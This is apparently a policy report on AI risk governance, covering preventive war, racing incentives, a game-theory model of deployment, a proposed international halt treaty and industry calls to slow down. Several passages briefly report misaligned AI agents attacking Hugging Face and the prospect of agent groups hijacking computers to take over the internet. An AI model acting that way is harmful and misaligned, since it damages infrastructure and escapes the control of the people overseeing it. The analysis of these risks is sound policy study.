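A state could start a preventive war over AI even if the danger it feared was impossible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how other governments might react if the United States seemed about to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Some strategists think such AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to win every contest of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this is possible, because a state would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But a government that believed in the advantage might fear for its country's survival and risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining it. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely this is.

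Adversaries might also blame the American government for what private companies do. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals by committing itself not to threaten their survival, even if it acquires the means. Some commitments would penalize the United States for breaking its promise, and others would remove the option of breaking it. Both are hard to make credible. A penalty that seems severe today may seem minor to a country that has since become far more powerful. The people in office, or their intentions, may also change. To the objection that reassurance is a concession, Patell and Guest reply that it would benefit the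 United States, which would suffer badly even in a war it won. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

Their strategy is most promising when the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Americans would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival puts the chance of each at 50 percent, given the ones before, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. Reassurance that lowered the third to 10 percent would reduce the total to 2.5 percent. A government that weighed this risk against the damage a war would do would probably hold back.

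A government that applied the one percent doctrine would not, because 2.5 percent is still above the 1 percent threshold. It would need to believe that the chance of American aggression was below 4 percent. Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons, and the United States would find it even harder to prove what its future leaders will want. Cheney's rule was an American response to other countries' weapons, but any nuclear power could apply it to American AI.

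### Racing to stay ahead

The usual argument for developing AI quickly is that someone worse will otherwise do it first. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules, and that the United States and its allies should not squander their advantage in computing power. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused. Alberto quotes his reason, "whoever wins AI wins", in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

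Suppose there is a one percent chance that a rival will gain decisive power through AI, and a one percent chance that a system built in haste will escape human control. An official who treats both as certain has compelling reasons both to build as fast as possible and to stop. The doctrine offers no way to choose between these policies, so in practice officials would follow whichever fear they already held, much as Parry accused the Bush administration of doing when it singled out Iraq.

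The ordinary test is how much each policy changes each risk. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a rival's dominance from 20 to 10 percent but raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 10 percent. Racing is then the worse choice if losing control would do more than twice as much harm as a rival's victory. People who agree on these probabilities might still disagree about racing, because someone who expects loss of control to mean extinction will probably oppose it, while someone who expects a few years of disruption probably will not.

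The argument for racing to build advanced AI is weaker if losing is survivable. RAND suggests that firms or countries that lose the race could still pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding and recovering from the damage AI causes. If so, officials who treat second place as fatal are overstating *L*, the loss they are trying to prevent.

### Why shared danger may not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) uses an economic model to challenge many people's expectation that a large enough danger would make everyone slow down. In the model, two players each decide when to deploy an extremely powerful AI system. The winner takes everything and the loser gets almost nothing. Deployment may also cause a catastrophe, which harms both players equally no matter who caused it.

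A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main result. The winner's prize is worth 100. Whoever deploys, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000 and nobody gets the prize. A player who deploys first can expect half of 100 minus half of 1,000, or −450. A player who lets the other go first can expect −500, so going first is better by 50. If each player would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the figures become −4,950 and −5,000, and the difference is still 50. The size of the loss doesn't change the difference because the expected loss is the same whichever player deploys. Both players would do better if neither deployed.

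Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Each player also ignores the harm to the other, so both deploy earlier than a planner who cared about both would. A smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

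The result depends on the assumption that the other player will go ahead anyway. In the simplified version, suppose that neither player loses anything if both wait. Waiting is then better as long as a player thinks the chance that the other will deploy is below 90 percent. With the larger catastrophe, the figure rises to 99 percent. So if there is any real prospect of mutual restraint, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a model in which players choose before the race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way.

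Both models may be partly correct. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the heads of the leading American companies publicly supported slowing down, which is some evidence that warning shots can change minds. But they have not yet shown how much they will slow down, and the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to a slowdown.

Tan proposes two remedies. Sharing the prize would reduce the reward for going first, and in the simplified version would remove it for a player guaranteed an equal share. Making developers liable for the full harm to both players would also close the suicide region. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter carelessness, because smaller disasters and extinction would come from the same failures. That is plausible for companies but much less so for governments, since nobody could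 make a great power pay damages.

### An international halt

MIRI wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it until developers could do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

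The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for other runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new systems on the scale of some that people already use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

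Limits on computing would not last without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, a developer could match a banned training run with about 1/59,000 of the computing. The draft therefore prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. It relies on few people having the skills to do this research, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments that do not trust one another could check compliance, but leaves open which research they should forbid.

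A partial halt would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would have to restrain countries that never signed, first through export controls and sanctions, and then through other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work. The halt would then depend on the same threat as MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

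*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) replies that such force would probably be unnecessary. If leaders understood that superintelligence threatened them as much as anyone, they would have no reason to defect, and the fear of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. But the most likely defector is a leader who does not believe in the danger. A treaty would still improve on MAIM because it would state its red line as a number and give inspectors access to the chips, but it would not remove the risk of war with a state that refused to comply.

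Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would also lose some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and give governments powers they could abuse. They think the alternatives are worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unmatched power. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four possible futures. They consider a halt low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for lasting authoritarian rule. They rate a race led by the American government high-risk for all of these except misuse, a world of mutual sabotage high-risk for war, and a lightly regulated world like today's high-risk for loss of control and misuse.

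People who favour a halt made these ratings. The low rating for war is the most doubtful, because it depends on the coalition holding together and rarely needing force. The comparison is still useful because it covers what each response would cause as well as what it would prevent.

Scher and colleagues also repeat that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That is ten times Cheney's threshold, and a halt could pass the ordinary test at a much lower probability. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would mean 60 million more deaths. If the halt also halved the risk of extinction, it would save as many lives in expectation as it lost when that risk was 1.5 percent. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would be 15 percent. A halt could even increase the danger if a secret project went ahead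 with less care than the open ones it replaced, so the case for a halt depends heavily on enforcement.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". He wrote that rules can destroy economic value, that they coerce people who doubt the danger and may be right, and that they often make a problem worse, especially when a technology is changing quickly. He rejected the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he thought this attitude provokes a backlash. He wanted limited rules while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones, and thought there was a decent chance that it eventually would.

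Unlike an official following the one percent doctrine, Amodei would use light measures partly to learn whether more burdensome ones are necessary, as a government might send inspectors before sending an army.

By September Amodei was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sceptics object that careless testing explains the attack, but this applies only to his second reason.

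Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that slowing down did not mean halting. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the systems of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now would be far more useful.

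Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to protect American dominance and exclude China. The condition makes sense to someone worried about losing both control of AI and the race with China, but it makes Chinese cooperation harder to get.

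Anthropic would also benefit commercially from a slowdown that preserved its lead, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims, and outside evaluators could help. If placing evaluators in all the leading companies cost 250 million dollars a year and prevented one in ten disasters costing 300 billion dollars each, it would break even if the annual chance of such a disaster were about 0.8 percent. It would also do little harm if the fear proved false.

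Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned the proposal into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also rejected comparing AI to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. Cheney's rule ignores the effect of such choices too, because it treats a threat as certain whatever anyone does to reduce it.

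### Comparing the responses

The table below is this report's own assessment. The threat is a rival gaining decisive power for racing, and mainly a catastrophe caused by AI for the other responses.

| Response | Cost if the threat is unreal | Reversibility | Risks created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | salaries, some delay, possible leaks of company secrets | easy to end or change | false reassurance if auditors miss a danger |
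| Enforced worldwide pause | years of lost medical and economic benefits | training can resume, but the lost years are gone | secret projects, intrusive surveillance, conflict with states that refuse |
| Racing | money, and safety work skipped for no reason | poor, since nobody can recall a dangerous system once copies spread | loss of control, preventive attack by a rival, concentrated power |
| Sabotage | an unjustified attack on another country | almost none | retaliation, war, rebuilding in secret |

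Audits rank first and sabotage last on these criteria, but the order could change if the danger were both likely and close. Audits alone would not stop a company or government determined to go ahead. A pause would require far greater sacrifices, but it might be the only one of the four to prevent a catastrophe that careful companies could not prevent on their own.

Advocates of a halt make a strong argument that starting with the least burdensome measure and waiting for proof may be irreversible too. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a system, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive. Meanwhile, chips keep spreading and states may build secret facilities.

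How much this matters depends on the probability. In the earlier example, a ten-year halt causes 60 million deaths and cuts the risk of extinction in half. If that risk is 10 percent, halting now saves a net 340 million lives on average. Waiting for a clear warning avoids those deaths if AI is safe, but it fails if the warning comes too late. Even with no false warnings, waiting is better only if a real warning has at least an 86 percent chance of coming in time. If the risk of extinction is 2 percent, that threshold falls to about 25 percent. An official who treated extinction as certain would halt immediately at either level of risk, even if a timely warning were likely.

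Governments could prepare to halt AI development without halting it now. Barnett and Scher recommend building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, and they think even people who doubt the need for a halt should support it. Officials could misuse a register of chips or the power to inspect laboratories, but an off switch would make it more likely that governments could still act on a late warning. Governments would need time to find the chips, train inspectors and negotiate access, so they would have to start building it before they had the evidence that would justify using it.
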